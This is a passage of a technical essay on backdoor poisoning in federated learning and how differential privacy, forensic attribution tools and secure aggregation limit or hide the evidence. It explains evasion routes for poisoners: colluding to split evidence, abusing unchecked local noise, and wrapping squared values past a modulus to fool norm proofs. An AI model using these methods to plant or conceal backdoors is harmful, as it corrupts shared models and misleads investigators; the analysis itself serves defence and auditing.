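| 1% | 9 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 10% | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

If a published ε of 1 compares training with and without a contributor, it counts as 2 here, and 7 colluders could be enough.

If a consortium finds a working backdoor under such a guarantee, then either there was a coalition, the guarantee wasn't really in force, the base rate was wrong, or the consortium was very unlucky. With ten hospitals and ε = 1, a coalition is a poor explanation, because even if all ten colluded, they could raise a one-in-a-million probability only to about 2%. A coalition is much more plausible with a million phones, because the theorem's bound depends on the number of phones rather than the number of people controlling them, and one attacker could infect 14 phones with the same malware.

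A failed privacy guarantee can easily be the best explanation for a backdoor. At ε = 1, a lone attacker can raise the backdoor's probability to at most 2.7 in a million. If there were a 1% chance that a software error had switched off the noise, and a lone attacker would then succeed 90% of the time, the combined probability would be 0.9%, over 3,000 times that limit. Such errors are enough of a concern that *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026), a study of how to test private training, checks whether its method can detect them. If the consortium finds one, a lone culprit becomes possible again, and the limits on what the model can reveal about that culprit no longer apply.

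The base rate is probably the weakest part of the inference, because nobody can retrain a large model enough times to measure a rate of one in a million. If the hospitals trained 100 models on data they knew to be clean and none had the backdoor, they could say with 95% confidence only that the base rate was below about 3%. The minimum coalition at ε = 1 would then be 4. They also chose this square after seeing it fool the model, so the relevant base rate is the one for any small mark that would have alarmed them equally, which is higher. An innocent source of such marks, like a screening unit that stamps its scans, would raise it further.

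The Gaussian form of the guarantee can give a higher minimum number of colluders. The shift μ grows to kμ for k contributors, and raising the probability of an outcome from one in a million to 90% takes a total shift of 6.03. At μ = 1, this requires 7 colluders, whereas the equivalent guarantee of ε = 4.4 and δ = 10⁻⁵ gives a minimum of 4. For Google's Spanish Gboard model, the published ε of 8.9 gives a minimum of 2 added phones, which the Gaussian form raises to about 5.

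Under a record-level guarantee, the same calculation gives a minimum number of poisoned records. At ε = 0.1 an attacker needs at least 138, which one hospital can easily supply, so the hospitals couldn't infer from a backdoor that several of them had colluded.

### Certifying a model before anyone attacks it

A consortium can also use these limits before training, to certify that no attack by up to k contributors could have a given effect. Xie and colleagues developed two such certificates for federated learning. One extends the lower bound on the attacker's loss function from poisoned records to malicious contributors. The other guarantees that the model's prediction for a particular input stays the same under such an attack.

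The prediction certificate uses the model's confidence, averaged over the randomness of training. Suppose that after honest training the average confidence for a scan is F_A for "tumour" and F_B for "healthy". Attackers can shrink F_A by a factor of at most e^(kε) and inflate F_B by the same factor. With δ = 0, "tumour" therefore stays ahead as long as

$$k < \frac{1}{2\varepsilon} \ln \frac{F_A}{F_B}$$

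At ε = 0.5, confidences of 95% and 5% are enough to tolerate 2 attackers. At ε = 0.1, the same confidences would tolerate 14, but the extra noise brings the two confidences closer together. If they became 55% and 45%, the certificate would cover only 1 attacker.

Xie and colleagues saw this trade-off in their experiments. They simulated 200 contributors training models to tell handwritten zeros from ones (MNIST) or photographs of aeroplanes from birds (CIFAR), and 805 Twitter accounts training a model to tell positive tweets from negative ones. For each setting they trained 1,000 models to estimate the average confidence. On the digits, the certificate covered the most attackers, about 4, at an ε of about 0.63, where the model was still 97% accurate on clean data. Stronger or weaker privacy lowered that number. The best ε was about 0.15 for the photographs and 0.22 for the tweets. The certificate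 also covered fewer attackers when contributors' data differed more from one another, as data from different hospitals would.

The floor on the attacker's cost, by contrast, rose every time ε fell. It requires only that honest training leave the model far from the attacker's goal, not that the model be confident. A model can meet that condition without being much use to its owners. The floor was close to what real attacks achieved with few attackers, but there was a gap with many, as in the experiments of Ma and colleagues. Attackers who multiplied their updates by 50 or 100 gained little, because the server clipped the updates afterwards.

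Certificates for records are much weaker than certificates for contributors at the same ε. On the digits, at an ε of about 0.4, the record-level version covered about 12 poisoned images, while the contributor-level version covered about 5 attackers, who together held roughly 1,250 images. The 5 fits poorly with the reported maximum of about 4 at ε = 0.63, but the contrast with 12 images is large either way. A hospital consortium would most likely have the record-level version, and an attack using 12 scans would be small.

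Estimating the average confidence also increases the privacy loss, because each of the 1,000 trained models uses the private data again. The total loss can be up to 1,000 times ε. Training fewer models reduces it but makes the certificate less certain. In one CIFAR example, certifying against 4 attackers with 80% confidence took a total ε of 10.15.

Newer certificates use the whole trade-off between the two kinds of error instead of a single pair of ε and δ. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) obtains stronger guarantees this way on MNIST and CIFAR-10. It also reports that an earlier certificate was flawed because it ignored how the influence of poisoned records grows with their number. The new method can cover an attacker who both poisons training data and alters the test image, but only if the alteration is small,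 with a length of at most 0.2 in one set of MNIST experiments. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning a single black pixel white is an alteration of length 1, so a bright square would be far outside the certificate. Hospitals that already have the stamped scan can avoid this restriction by certifying the prediction for that scan, which the theorem of Xie and colleagues allows.

### Using poison to measure privacy

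If privacy limits poisoning, then successful poisoning shows that privacy is limited. Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, used this to measure how private a training procedure really is. They trained 500 models on clean data and 500 on data with k poisoned records, and counted how often a test for the poison came out positive. If this happened with probability p₁ on poisoned data and p₀ on clean data, then for δ = 0 the true ε must satisfy

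$$\varepsilon \ge \frac{1}{k} \ln \frac{p_1}{p_0}$$

The estimate of each probability was cautious, so even perfect results in all 500 trials could show an ε of only 4.54.

The ratio p₁/p₀ measures both the strength of the attack and its detectability. If the test is whether the backdoor works, p₁ is the attack's success rate and also the test's power to detect poisoning, while p₀ is the test's false accusation rate. *A General Framework for Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2022) notes that Ma and colleagues had studied how privacy affects poisoning, whereas auditors use poisoning to study privacy.

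An ordinary backdoor was a poor way to measure ε. Jagielski and colleagues stamped a white five-by-five-pixel square on pictures of clothing, and the audit never showed an ε above 0.11, even without noise. Clipping alone had weakened the attack, although clipping without noise gives no formal privacy. The researchers then designed poison that pushes the model in the direction in which honest data varies least, where even a small push stands out. This worked better, but on a dataset of shopping records it still showed an ε of only 0.46 when the proven limit was 4.

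Random starting parameters also made the poison harder to detect. In one series of experiments without noise, the new attack reached the maximum of 4.54 when every model started from the same parameters, but only 0.09 when the starting parameters varied most.

Later audits came much closer to the proven limits. *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (2025) plants thousands of canaries (artificial contributions that the auditor tries to detect) and gets nearly exact results from a single training run. But its auditors control the canaries' gradients directly and see every intermediate model. *Let's Ask Gauss* reports recovering 63% to 84% of the theoretical limit, also in one run.

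Planted data can also be detectable but of little use for an accusation. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) describes fine-tuning a small Gemma 3 language model with very little noise and canaries that appeared only once. Only the best type of canary passed a threshold of 75% detection at a 25% false alarm rate. At that rate, an investigator testing nine innocent hospitals would expect to accuse about two.

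The training procedure can also remove poison, leaving less evidence of it. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, repeated the 2020 attack at a proven ε of 10 and measured an ε of 2.93 on CIFAR-10 and 3.46 on MNIST. They then added a filter that scores each record by its own gradient and regularly drops the highest-scoring records in each class. The measured ε fell to 0 on both datasets, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, and the proven guarantee stayed the same. A poisoned record that the filter drops early has little effect on the model and leaves little for an investigator to find. Modi and colleagues acknowledge that a measured 0 may also mean current audits have a blind spot.

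### Whether harmful attacks are always traceable

The same ratio measures an attack's harm and its detectability, which might suggest that any attack strong enough to matter is strong enough to trace. Jia and colleagues' experiments with a complete archive of updates seemed to support this, since attackers could evade their method only by giving up most of the attack's effect. If this held in general, a consortium could adopt differential privacy without worrying that it might shield a harmful member.

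The argument assumes that a harmful attack makes some bad outcome much more likely than honest training does. This is true of a backdoor that would almost never arise by chance, but some attacks only make an ordinary failure more common. Suppose that honest training has a 10% chance of producing a model that misses a rare cancer. At contributor-level ε = 1, one hospital could raise that chance to 27%. The increase would matter a great deal to patients, but an investigator who accused someone whenever a model had this flaw would make an accusation after 10% of honest training runs and 27% of poisoned ones.

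The argument also holds only if evidence of an attack is evidence of who carried it out. A backdoor that appears with probability 0.9 after an attack and one in a million without one is overwhelming evidence that somebody attacked. But it may not be evidence of who did, because different hospitals could have changed the model in the same way. Jia and colleagues could name the attackers only because they had the individual updates.

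Colluders can divide the evidence among themselves as well as the work. In the example with 14 colluders at ε = 1, the attack multiplies the probability of the backdoor by 900,000, but no single colluder accounts for more than a factor of e. If any one of them had not taken part, the backdoor would still appear with a probability of at least 33%. Even an investigator who knew the other thirteen and thought the fourteenth was 50% likely to be guilty could raise that probability to at most 73% by examining the model.

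Extra colluders can make each one's part even harder to detect. Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) explain in *Truth Serum* that adding many identical copies of a record makes it harder to tell whether the original was in the training set, since the model behaves much the same either way. Colluders could benefit from the same effect if thirty of them sent the same poison when fourteen would have been enough. Differential privacy would also still protect them after their attack, because it holds for any dataset, including a poisoned one.

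A large ε makes the guarantee too weak to support the argument. At ε = 8, two contributors could be enough to install a backdoor with a base rate of one in a million, or one contributor if the base rate is one in a thousand. The guarantee also allows an investigator a nearly perfect test at this ε, so it doesn't limit the poisoner or the investigator much. Whether the attack works and whether anyone can trace it then depend on details such as the trigger, the clipping and the starting parameters.

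## What clipping and noise do to training records and attribution scores

The limits described so far apply to an investigator who has only the released model. The server may also hold records from training, such as the updates that hospital 7 sent. Whether those records are still useful depends on who added the noise and when, and an investigator cannot determine either from the values of ε and δ.

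### What the guarantee covers

Differential privacy limits what people can learn from whatever the training procedure releases. *Protecting trained models in privacy preserving federated learning* (2024), a blog post from the UK government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, therefore classes it as output privacy, which limits what a trained model can reveal about the individuals in its training data. A trusted server can keep unreleased records in its own files without breaking the guarantee.

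In practice, the server often has access to the exact updates. Flower Labs' *Source code for flwr.server.strategy.dp_fixed_clipping* (2025) shows that in Flower, a software framework for federated learning, the server clips and averages the updates itself and adds the noise last, so it could save every exact update. The differential privacy guarantee would not protect these saved copies if someone later stole them. An investigator who used them to name a hospital would also release new information, causing further privacy loss.

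The server can save the noisy models from each round more freely. Fu, Wang and Chandrasekaran (2026) point out in *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation* that the standard way of calculating ε already covers the whole sequence of models, so keeping or even publishing every checkpoint causes no further privacy loss. Some newer calculations reach a smaller ε by assuming that nobody sees the intermediate models, so a consortium that wants to use those models as evidence can't rely on these calculations.

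### Three places to add the noise

With central noise, as in Flower's code, an investigator can compute influence scores from the saved updates as if no privacy technology were in use.

With local noise, each contributor clips its own update and adds noise before sending it, so the server can save only noisy updates. Each update needs enough noise to hide it on its own, with a standard deviation of σC in each parameter. When the server averages m updates, the noise partly cancels, leaving a standard deviation of σC/√m, compared with σC/m for central noise. That is about 3 times as much noise for ten hospitals and 100 times for 10,000 phones.

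With distributed noise, each of m contributors adds noise with a standard deviation of σC/√m, and secure aggregation shows the server only the sum. The total noise has a standard deviation of σC, the same as with central noise. A single share is much too small to hide an update (for 10,000 phones it is 0.01σC), so the privacy of each update depends on secure aggregation. A dishonest contributor can leave out its share, but with ten hospitals this lowers the standard deviation of the total noise by only about 5%.

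| Where the noise is added | What the server can save | Noise in a saved update | Noise in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrally | Every exact update | None | σC/m |
| By each contributor | Every noisy update | σC | σC/√m |
| In shares inside a secure sum | Only the noisy sum | No separate updates | σC/m |

Central and distributed noise can produce equally noisy models with the same published ε but leave investigators very different records. A consortium that expects to investigate its members should ask where the noise is added as well as how large ε is.

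### One poisoned update

Suppose hospital 7 sends an oversized update to overwhelm the other nine. McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, give the usual clipping rule, which multiplies an update Δ by

$$\min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}\right)$$

where ‖Δ‖ is its length. In a model with two parameters and C = 1, the poisoned update (30, 40) has length 50 and becomes (0.6, 0.8). An honest update of (4, −3) has length 5 and becomes (0.8, −0.6). After clipping both have length 1, so an investigator with only the clipped versions can't see that one of them was ten times as long as the other.

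Both updates still point in their original directions. FLForensics needs only the directions, because it rescales every update to length one before scoring it. McMahan and colleagues also tried clipping each layer separately. This keeps the direction within each layer but can change the direction of the whole update, because some layers shrink more than others.

Noise does hide an update's direction. With a million parameters and local noise at σ = 5, the noise has length 5,000C and the clipped update has length at most C, so the noisy update points in an almost random direction. Someone searching the archive for unusual updates would therefore find none.

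An investigator who has found the backdoor can restrict the measurement of each noisy update to the direction of the gradient of the loss on the stamped scan. In that direction, the noise has a standard deviation of only 5C, and the poison contributes up to C. By the Gaussian power formula with μ = 1/σ = 0.2, one measurement gives a power of 1.7% at a false accusation rate of 1%.

The evidence builds up if the hospital poisons its update in every round. Over T rounds the poison adds up to as much as T·C, while the standard deviation of the summed noise grows only to √T·σC. The strength of the evidence is therefore

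$$\mu = \frac{\sqrt{T}}{\sigma}$$

| Rounds with σ = 5 | μ | Power at α = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.7% |
| 25 | 1 | 9.2% |
| 100 | 2 | 37% |
| 400 | 4 | 95% |

This example assumes that the poison makes up all of each update and that honest updates average zero along the chosen direction. If only 30% of each update's length lies along that direction, μ after 400 rounds is 1.2 and the power is 13%. Restoring the original power would take about 11 times as many rounds. Averaging also doesn't remove the bias of an innocent screening clinic, so the investigator still needs something like the second score in FLForensics to clear the clinic.

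*Measuring the Hidden Cost of Data Valuation through Collective Disclosure* (Mesana, Caporossi and Gambs, 2025) shows that averaging can overcome noise in a different setting. It simulates a union that holds its members' Yelp reviews, converts each one to a list of 1,024 numbers and releases noisy copies to a buyer, with ε = 1 per copy. After about ten copies of every review, the buyer could reliably identify the most valuable reviews. Unlike reviews, model updates change from round to round, but poisoned data can keep shifting them in the same direction.

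None of this violates differential privacy, since σ must grow with √T to keep the overall guarantee the same. Keeping μ at 1 across 400 rounds requires σ = 20. The noise hides a phone that takes part once better than a hospital that takes part in every round.

### How local noise gives a manipulator cover

These calculations assume that hospital 7 adds its noise honestly, but with local noise nobody checks. The noise should have a standard deviation of 5C in every direction, so the hospital can send a push of 5C along the poisoned direction, five times what clipping was supposed to allow. A single update of this kind would look like ordinary noise.

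Cheu, Smith and Ullman showed in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* (2019) that this weakness is general. Their simplest example is randomised response, in which each phone holds a private value of +1 or −1 and sometimes reports the opposite. Suppose 10,000 phones each report the truth with probability 55%, which gives an ε of about 0.2. The reports carry so little information that the server has to multiply them by 10 to estimate the average value correctly.

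Suppose an attacker controls 100 phones whose true value is −1. If the attacker changes their values to +1 and otherwise follows the rules, the estimated average rises by 0.02. If the attacker skips the randomisation and has every phone report +1, each report counts as +10 instead of an average of −1, and the estimate rises by 0.11. The estimate's random error is about 0.1, so the attack might go unnoticed.

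The server also learns very little about any one phone from one report. An honest phone with a value of −1 has a 45% chance of reporting +1, so a report of +1 can raise the odds that the attacker controls the phone by a factor of at most 2.2. If the probability was 1% before the report, the phone would still be about 98% likely to be honest. Here too, the server learns more from repeated reports. An honest phone that randomises afresh each time has at most a 6 in a million chance of reporting +1 twenty times in a row, so a careful attacker would have to mix in some reports of −1 and lose some influence.

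Cheu and colleagues proved that a different protocol can't remove the problem. If m of n contributors are manipulators, they can shift an average by about

$$\frac{m}{\varepsilon n}$$

for small ε, whereas lying about their data shifts it by about m/n. For every local protocol in which each contributor sends one message, there is an attack that the server can't reliably distinguish from honest reports about a population with a different average. In such a case, the server can't establish whether anyone cheated, let alone who did.

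The shift is about √d times larger (ignoring a logarithmic factor) when the server estimates how often each of d possible values occurs, such as each word in a dictionary. At ε = 1 and with 10,000 words, manipulators who make up roughly 1% of contributors could make the result useless. When the server averages gradients, which is closer to joint training, the shift stays near m/(εn). The proof covers protocols with a single round of messages, so it applies to one round of training at a time and doesn't rule out catching a manipulator over many rounds.

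Cheu and colleagues found that some popular protocols allow much more manipulation than necessary, and that protocols which compress each report to a single bit can come close to the best possible resistance. They also suggest checking that contributors run the correct randomisation software, or using cryptography to imitate central noise. Distributed noise is one way to do the latter.

Researchers have since found ways to catch careless manipulators. *Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies attacks that inflate the estimated frequency of chosen items. In one common protocol, each report is a list of ones and zeros with one entry per item, and noise makes the number of ones vary across honest reports. The standard attack sets the target items to one, then adds ones elsewhere until the total matches the number expected in an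 honest report. The fake reports therefore all have the same total, which makes them suspicious.

Their detector looks for statistical anomalies of this kind and needs no prior knowledge of the attack. In most tests against the standard attack, it reached an F1 score of about 0.8, compared with 0.3 for an earlier method. F1 combines the share of accusations that are correct with the share of culprits found. If both were 80%, one in five accusations would be wrong, which may be acceptable for discarding phones' reports but not for accusing a hospital.

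Li and colleagues also designed an attack that varies the number of ones to imitate honest noise. This made individual attackers hard to identify, so they built a second detector that detects only whether an attack took place. It was 100% accurate in almost all the settings they tested. This result is compatible with the theorem of Cheu and colleagues, which establishes only that some attacks escape detection.

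A manipulator who lies about its data but follows the protocol is indistinguishable from an honest contributor who really has that data, though it gives up the extra influence it could gain by breaking the protocol. In any single round, this is true of a hospital that trains on stamped scans and adds its noise honestly. But few honest hospitals would have data that teaches the model to ignore tumours next to a white square, so evidence against the hospital can still grow over many rounds, as √T/σ.

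### Releasing influence scores privately

Suppose an investigator has good records and computes an influence score for every training record. The hospitals may want to see these scores, but a patient's score can reveal that the patient was in the training data or has an unusual condition. The investigator could add noise to the scores before releasing them, but Fu and colleagues found serious obstacles to this approach.

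The amount of noise depends on the sensitivity, which is the most that changing one record could change the released result. One common influence score estimates how the model's loss on a test example z would change without the training record z_j:

$$v_j = -\nabla \ell(z)^{\top} A \, \nabla \ell(z_j)$$

The two gradients have no fixed maximum length, and the matrix A can make the score far larger. A is approximately the inverse of the loss function's curvature, so in a direction where the curvature is 0.001, A multiplies the gradient by about 1,000. In a small network that Fu and colleagues trained on handwritten digits, most curvature values lay between −0.01 and 0.01. Values close to zero can make the score arbitrarily large, so its sensitivity has no limit.

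Researchers often add a small constant λ to the curvature to keep the scores stable. If no curvature value is negative, A can then multiply by at most 1/λ. But λ is typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the limit can be as high as 1,000. When some values are negative, there may be no limit, since a curvature of −0.01 and a λ of 0.01 add to zero.

Clipping does set a limit, but a low limit erases differences between the most influential records, and a high one requires more noise. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, most scores were close to zero (around 0.00001) and a few were around 10. In a simplified case where the investigator clips the scores directly, a limit of 0.01 would reduce scores of 10 and 0.02 to the same value, 0.01. A limit of 10 would preserve that difference, but noise large enough to hide a score of 10 would also hide nearly all the others. Even with tight clipping, the estimated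 sensitivity in the experiment was larger than the average score.

An investigator might tolerate tight clipping alone, because the records at the clipping limit still make a useful list of suspects. Noise is the bigger problem. A score between −γ and γ has a sensitivity of 2γ, so at ε = 1 the usual Laplace noise has a standard deviation of 2.8γ, nearly three times the highest possible score. A better-designed score wouldn't help much, because the earlier limits on power apply to published scores as well as published models.

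Shapley values, which average a record's effect on accuracy over many possible training sets, have a similar problem. Fu and colleagues changed one label in a small dataset of digits and recalculated the scores with five methods. The largest change in any score was about equal to the average score with the best method, between 4 and 5 times the average with three others, and over 100 times the average with the simplest.

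Scores that sum gradient products over training, like those in FLForensics, are more compatible with differential privacy. If the training was differentially private, anyone with the saved models can compute a score for their own record, and that score reveals no more about the other records than the models already did. A hospital could therefore learn the scores of its own scans. The training's privacy guarantee does not cover publishing everyone's scores, because each score also depends directly on the record it describes.

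Fu and colleagues measured how much private training changes these scores. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with clipping alone and with both clipping and noise, then compared the 100 most influential training images for a sample of test images. With a simple score called TracIn, the two lists shared 52% of their images at ε = 68, 46% at ε = 7 and 47% at ε = 4. With a more elaborate score, the overlap was about 40% at all three values of ε.

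An investigator who followed up the top 100 records would therefore miss about half of the top 100 from the noise-free model. Still, two random lists of 100 out of 50,000 images would share only 0.2% of their entries, so much of the information survives. The overlap barely changed as privacy became stronger, which suggests that some of the loss may come from ordinary differences between training runs.

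Private training interfered much less with a coarser task. When the researchers altered 10% of the training labels and used the scores to find them, it made detection only slightly worse. The scores might also help find stamped tumour scans labelled "healthy", since these are mislabelled too. But the model can learn the pattern these scans share, and their labels may then no longer stand out.

Methods based on locality fare better in principle. For a given test example, threshold k-nearest-neighbour Shapley counts the training records within a fixed distance and how many of them have the right label. If no records are that close, it uses a constant. Adding or removing one record changes these counts by at most one, so a little noise protects them, and the scores are computed from the noisy counts. Fu and colleagues compared 11 families of methods and rated only this one as having a firm limit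 on sensitivity, but the rating was qualitative and they did not measure the method's accuracy. The method also scores records by their similarity to the test example, not by their effect on a neural network, so it may miss how the network learned the backdoor.

### From records to hospitals

Fu and colleagues studied individual records, but the consortium wants to identify a hospital, which is much easier if the guarantee protects individual records. Suppose hospital 7 poisoned 250 scans, each with a clipped score of γ, and the investigator publishes only one total per hospital. The poison adds 250γ to hospital 7's total. Changing one record changes that total by at most 2γ, so at ε = 1 the noise is still only 2.8γ, about 1% of the poison's contribution.

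This works only if the scores come from a privately trained sequence of models. Otherwise one record can also change every other record's score by changing the model. Each set of totals the investigator publishes adds to the privacy loss from training.

Noisy counts can work in the same way. For the scan with the white square, each hospital could report how many similar training scans it had labelled "healthy". At ε = 1 the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4, so a count of 250 would stand out among counts near zero. However, the similarity measure would have to be sensitive to the square, and a small square might barely affect a pixel-by-pixel comparison of whole images.

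If the guarantee protects whole hospitals, totals don't help the investigator. Hospital 7 can move its own total across the total's full range, so the noise must be large enough to hide the difference the investigator wants to see. The pessimistic conclusions about records then apply fully to organisations too.

The test example may also need protection. The tumour scan that exposed the backdoor belongs to a patient, and Fu and colleagues warn that influence scores can reveal information about the test data to the owners of the training data, for example in a federation of hospitals.

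### TraceFL and its three noise settings

*TraceFL* (Gill, Anwar and Gulzar, 2023) seems to contradict much of this. It presents a tool that traces a model's prediction back to a contributor, and reports that the tool did so with 100% accuracy when differential privacy was on.

TraceFL first measures how strongly each neuron in the shared model affects the prediction. It then calculates how much of each neuron's output comes from each contributor's weights, adds up these amounts, counting later layers more heavily, and ranks the contributors. In the privacy experiment, an early GPT model with 117 million parameters learned to sort encyclopaedia entries from DBpedia into 14 categories. Ten contributors took part in each round.

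Gill and colleagues tried three combinations of noise and clipping limit, citing McMahan and colleagues for the settings. In the original work, the noise is the standard deviation added to each parameter of the average update, which equals σC/m. The noise multiplier is therefore

$$\sigma = \frac{\text{noise} \times m}{C}$$

McMahan and colleagues chose m to make σ equal to 1 in all three cases. For their dataset of 763,430 Reddit users, this required well over a thousand users per round. With ten contributors, the same noise gives a multiplier at least a hundred times smaller.

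| Noise | C | Users per round for σ = 1 | ε at δ = 10⁻⁹ after 5,000 rounds | σ with ten contributors | TraceFL's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 15 | 5,000 | 4.6 | 0.002 | 100% |
| 0.006 | 10 | 1,667 | 2.3 | 0.006 | 100% |
| 0.012 | 15 | 1,250 | 2.0 | 0.008 | 100% |

The values of ε in the table apply only to the large rounds. With ten contributors, even the most private of the three settings has μ = 1/0.008 = 125 for one contributor in one round. A μ of 3 already means almost no privacy. If the listed noise values were themselves the multipliers, μ would still be at least 83. Flower Labs recommends a multiplier of 1 or more for strong privacy. McMahan and colleagues ran the third setting with 100 users per round, ten times as many as in TraceFL's experiment, and still called the guarantee vacuous.

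The noise still reduced the model's own accuracy, from 97% at the lowest setting to 89% at the highest. If the server added the noise to all 117 million parameters, the noise would have had a total length of about 130, while the average update could be no longer than 15. A consortium with these settings could lose accuracy and gain practically no protection for its members.

The server also had access to every contributor's model, which TraceFL needs for its ranking. Gill and colleagues built TraceFL in Flower. If they used central noise as in Flower's code, the server added noise only to the combined model and left the individual models exact. TraceFL might then work well even with a much larger σ, as long as the shared model remained usable. With distributed noise, TraceFL would have no individual models to rank.

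The 100% figure also measures an easier task than finding a poisoner. TraceFL is counted as correct if the top-ranked contributor has training data with the predicted label, and several of the ten contributors may have had such data. A separate experiment, without differential privacy, is closer to the hospitals' problem. Gill and colleagues switched one label in one contributor's data, for example from cancer-associated tissue to fat in colon images, and tested whether TraceFL could find the faulty contributor among ten. Its accuracy averaged 99.3% over 18 combinations of dataset and data distribution. This suggests that a server with every model can find one faulty contributor among ten, at least when the fault is simple mislabelling, but the experiment did not include a hidden trigger.

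## What secure aggregation removes from the record

Differential privacy adds noise that obscures the evidence in an update, but enough rounds can make that evidence detectable again. Secure aggregation leaves the sum exact but hides the individual updates completely, so tools like FLForensics and TraceFL lack the input they need.

### How the masks cancel

Many current systems build on a protocol designed for phones in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017). Each pair of contributors agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it. All arithmetic is modulo a fixed number, so totals wrap round like the hours on a clock.

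Suppose three hospitals want to add their numbers, 5, 2 and 9, modulo 100. Hospitals 1 and 2 share the mask 30, hospitals 1 and 3 share 45, and hospitals 2 and 3 share 70. In each pair, the hospital listed first adds the mask.

| Hospital | Input | Masks | What the server sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | +30, +45 | 80 |
| 2 | 2 | −30, +70 | 42 |
| 3 | 9 | −45, −70 | 94 |

Hospital 3's result is −106, which is 94 modulo 100. The server adds 80, 42 and 94 to get 216, or 16 modulo 100. This is the sum of 5, 2 and 9, because every mask is added once and subtracted once.

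A real update needs a separate mask for each parameter. Exchanging millions of random numbers would use a lot of bandwidth, so each pair of contributors agrees on a short seed and expands it into the same long list of random-looking numbers. To agree on seeds, every contributor creates a secret key and a matching public key, and the server passes the public keys around. Either member of a pair can compute the shared seed from its own secret key and the other's public key, but the server can't because it has only the public keys.

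If hospital 3 loses its connection before sending anything, its masks no longer cancel. The server gets 80 + 42, or 22 modulo 100, when the correct sum of the remaining inputs is 7. To prepare for this, each contributor splits its secret key into shares at the start and gives one to every other contributor. Any t shares are enough to rebuild the key, and fewer than t reveal nothing about it. The remaining hospitals send their shares of hospital 3's key to the server, which recomputes the masks 45 and 70 and subtracts them.

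But hospital 3 may only have been slow. If its masked value, 94, arrived after the server had recomputed the masks, the server could subtract them and read the true value, 9. Each contributor therefore also adds a personal mask (left out of the table) and shares out that mask's seed in the same way. Honest contributors help the server remove a contributor's personal mask if its update arrived, or rebuild its key if the update didn't arrive, but never both for the same contributor.

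Secure aggregation takes fairly little server time. In simulations with 1,000 contributors each submitting 100,000 numbers, the server needed about 5 seconds per sum when everyone stayed connected and nearly 7 minutes when 30% dropped out.

### Why a masked update proves nothing later

After a round, the server has the sum, the public keys and each client's masked update. It can remove the personal masks, but the pairwise masks remain. Bonawitz and colleagues state that if these masks are truly random, the masked updates look completely random except for their sum.

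In the example, the server would also have seen 80, 42 and 94 if hospital 1 had sent 9, hospital 3 had sent 5 and their shared mask had been 41 instead of 45. Any three inputs that add up to 16 fit the record, each with exactly 100 of the million possible sets of masks. The record is therefore equally probable whichever of these inputs the hospitals sent, so it gives the server no reason to shift suspicion from one hospital to another. If the 9 was poison, the server can't prove that hospital 3 sent it or rule out hospital 1.

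Saving the masked updates from every round doesn't help, because each round's masks hide the inputs equally well. The server still has a list of participants for each sum, which can provide some evidence when the participants change between rounds.

In practice the masks are generated from seeds, so a hospital that kept its secret key could still reveal what it sent. The investigator would check the key against the stored public key, then recompute the masks and remove them, which could clear an innocent hospital. However, the protocol creates new keys for every sum and doesn't require anyone to keep the old ones, so a missing key is not evidence of guilt. If at least t of the other hospitals had kept their shares, they could rebuild the key without the suspect's consent, but only by breaking the rule that protects everyone's updates. Once the keys and shares are gone, no one can recover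 what the suspect sent.

The hospitals could also declare what they sent. If they declare 5, 2 and 5, the total is 12 instead of 16, so at least one of them is lying, but it could be any of the three. Two colluding hospitals could make false declarations that add up correctly.

*FASIL*, by Karakoç, Güvenç Paltun and colleagues, describes a system of spot checks that has to deal with this problem. Contributors mask their updates in pieces, and the server chooses some pieces for them to reveal. With some masking schemes, a contributor can reveal a false value along with a false mask that makes it fit. With these schemes, the server has to make every contributor reveal the same piece and compare the total with the masked sum, and colluders may still escape detection. A contributor can't substitute a false value in this way if it had to make a binding commitment during training.

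As Bagdasaryan and colleagues wrote in 2018, secure aggregation "provably prevents anyone from auditing participants' data or updates". They argued that inspecting updates wouldn't have stopped the attack they designed, because an attacker can train a malicious model to look ordinary. Their attack evaded detectors that compared each submitted model with the shared one.

That argument is about catching an attacker during training, when nobody knows what the backdoor is. FLForensics, which starts from a misclassified input, identified even attackers who had disguised their updates. Secure aggregation may therefore hinder a later investigation more than it hinders a defence during training.

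### Checking updates that nobody can read

The original protocol doesn't check what contributors send. Hospital 7 could multiply its update by 50, and the server couldn't clip it because it can't see individual updates. This also undermines the limits that differential privacy places on a poisoner, which depend on every update being clipped.

One remedy is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about hidden numbers is true without revealing anything else about them. Bonawitz and colleagues considered such proofs in 2017 but estimated that even one would require more resources than the rest of the protocol.

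*RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) describes a more efficient method. For every number in its update, each contributor sends a commitment, a short cryptographic value that hides the number but prevents the contributor from changing it later. The commitments also serve as the masked update, because the server can combine them to obtain the sum. The contributor then sends either a range proof, which shows that every number lies between fixed limits, or a norm proof, which shows that the update's length as a vector is below a limit.

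A norm proof alone would not be safe, because squares wrap round too. Modulo 100, the square of 10 is 0, so an update made entirely of tens would seem to have length zero. The real modulus is enormous, but a malicious client can choose numbers large enough for their squares to wrap round it. RoFL therefore requires a range proof for every number before it checks the sum of the squares.

When a contributor only has to prove that its numbers are within a range, the server can save time by checking a random selection of them. It makes the selection after the contributor has committed to the numbers and can no longer change them. If 1% of the numbers are out of range and the server checks 500, it has a 0.7% chance of missing them all. An attacker who changes only a few numbers would probably escape detection, but Lycklama and colleagues think that such an attack would have to be extremely sophisticated.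 In *ACORN*, Bell, Gascón and colleagues (2023) disagree with this approach when discussing another system, because changing one or a few numbers by a large amount can corrupt a model.

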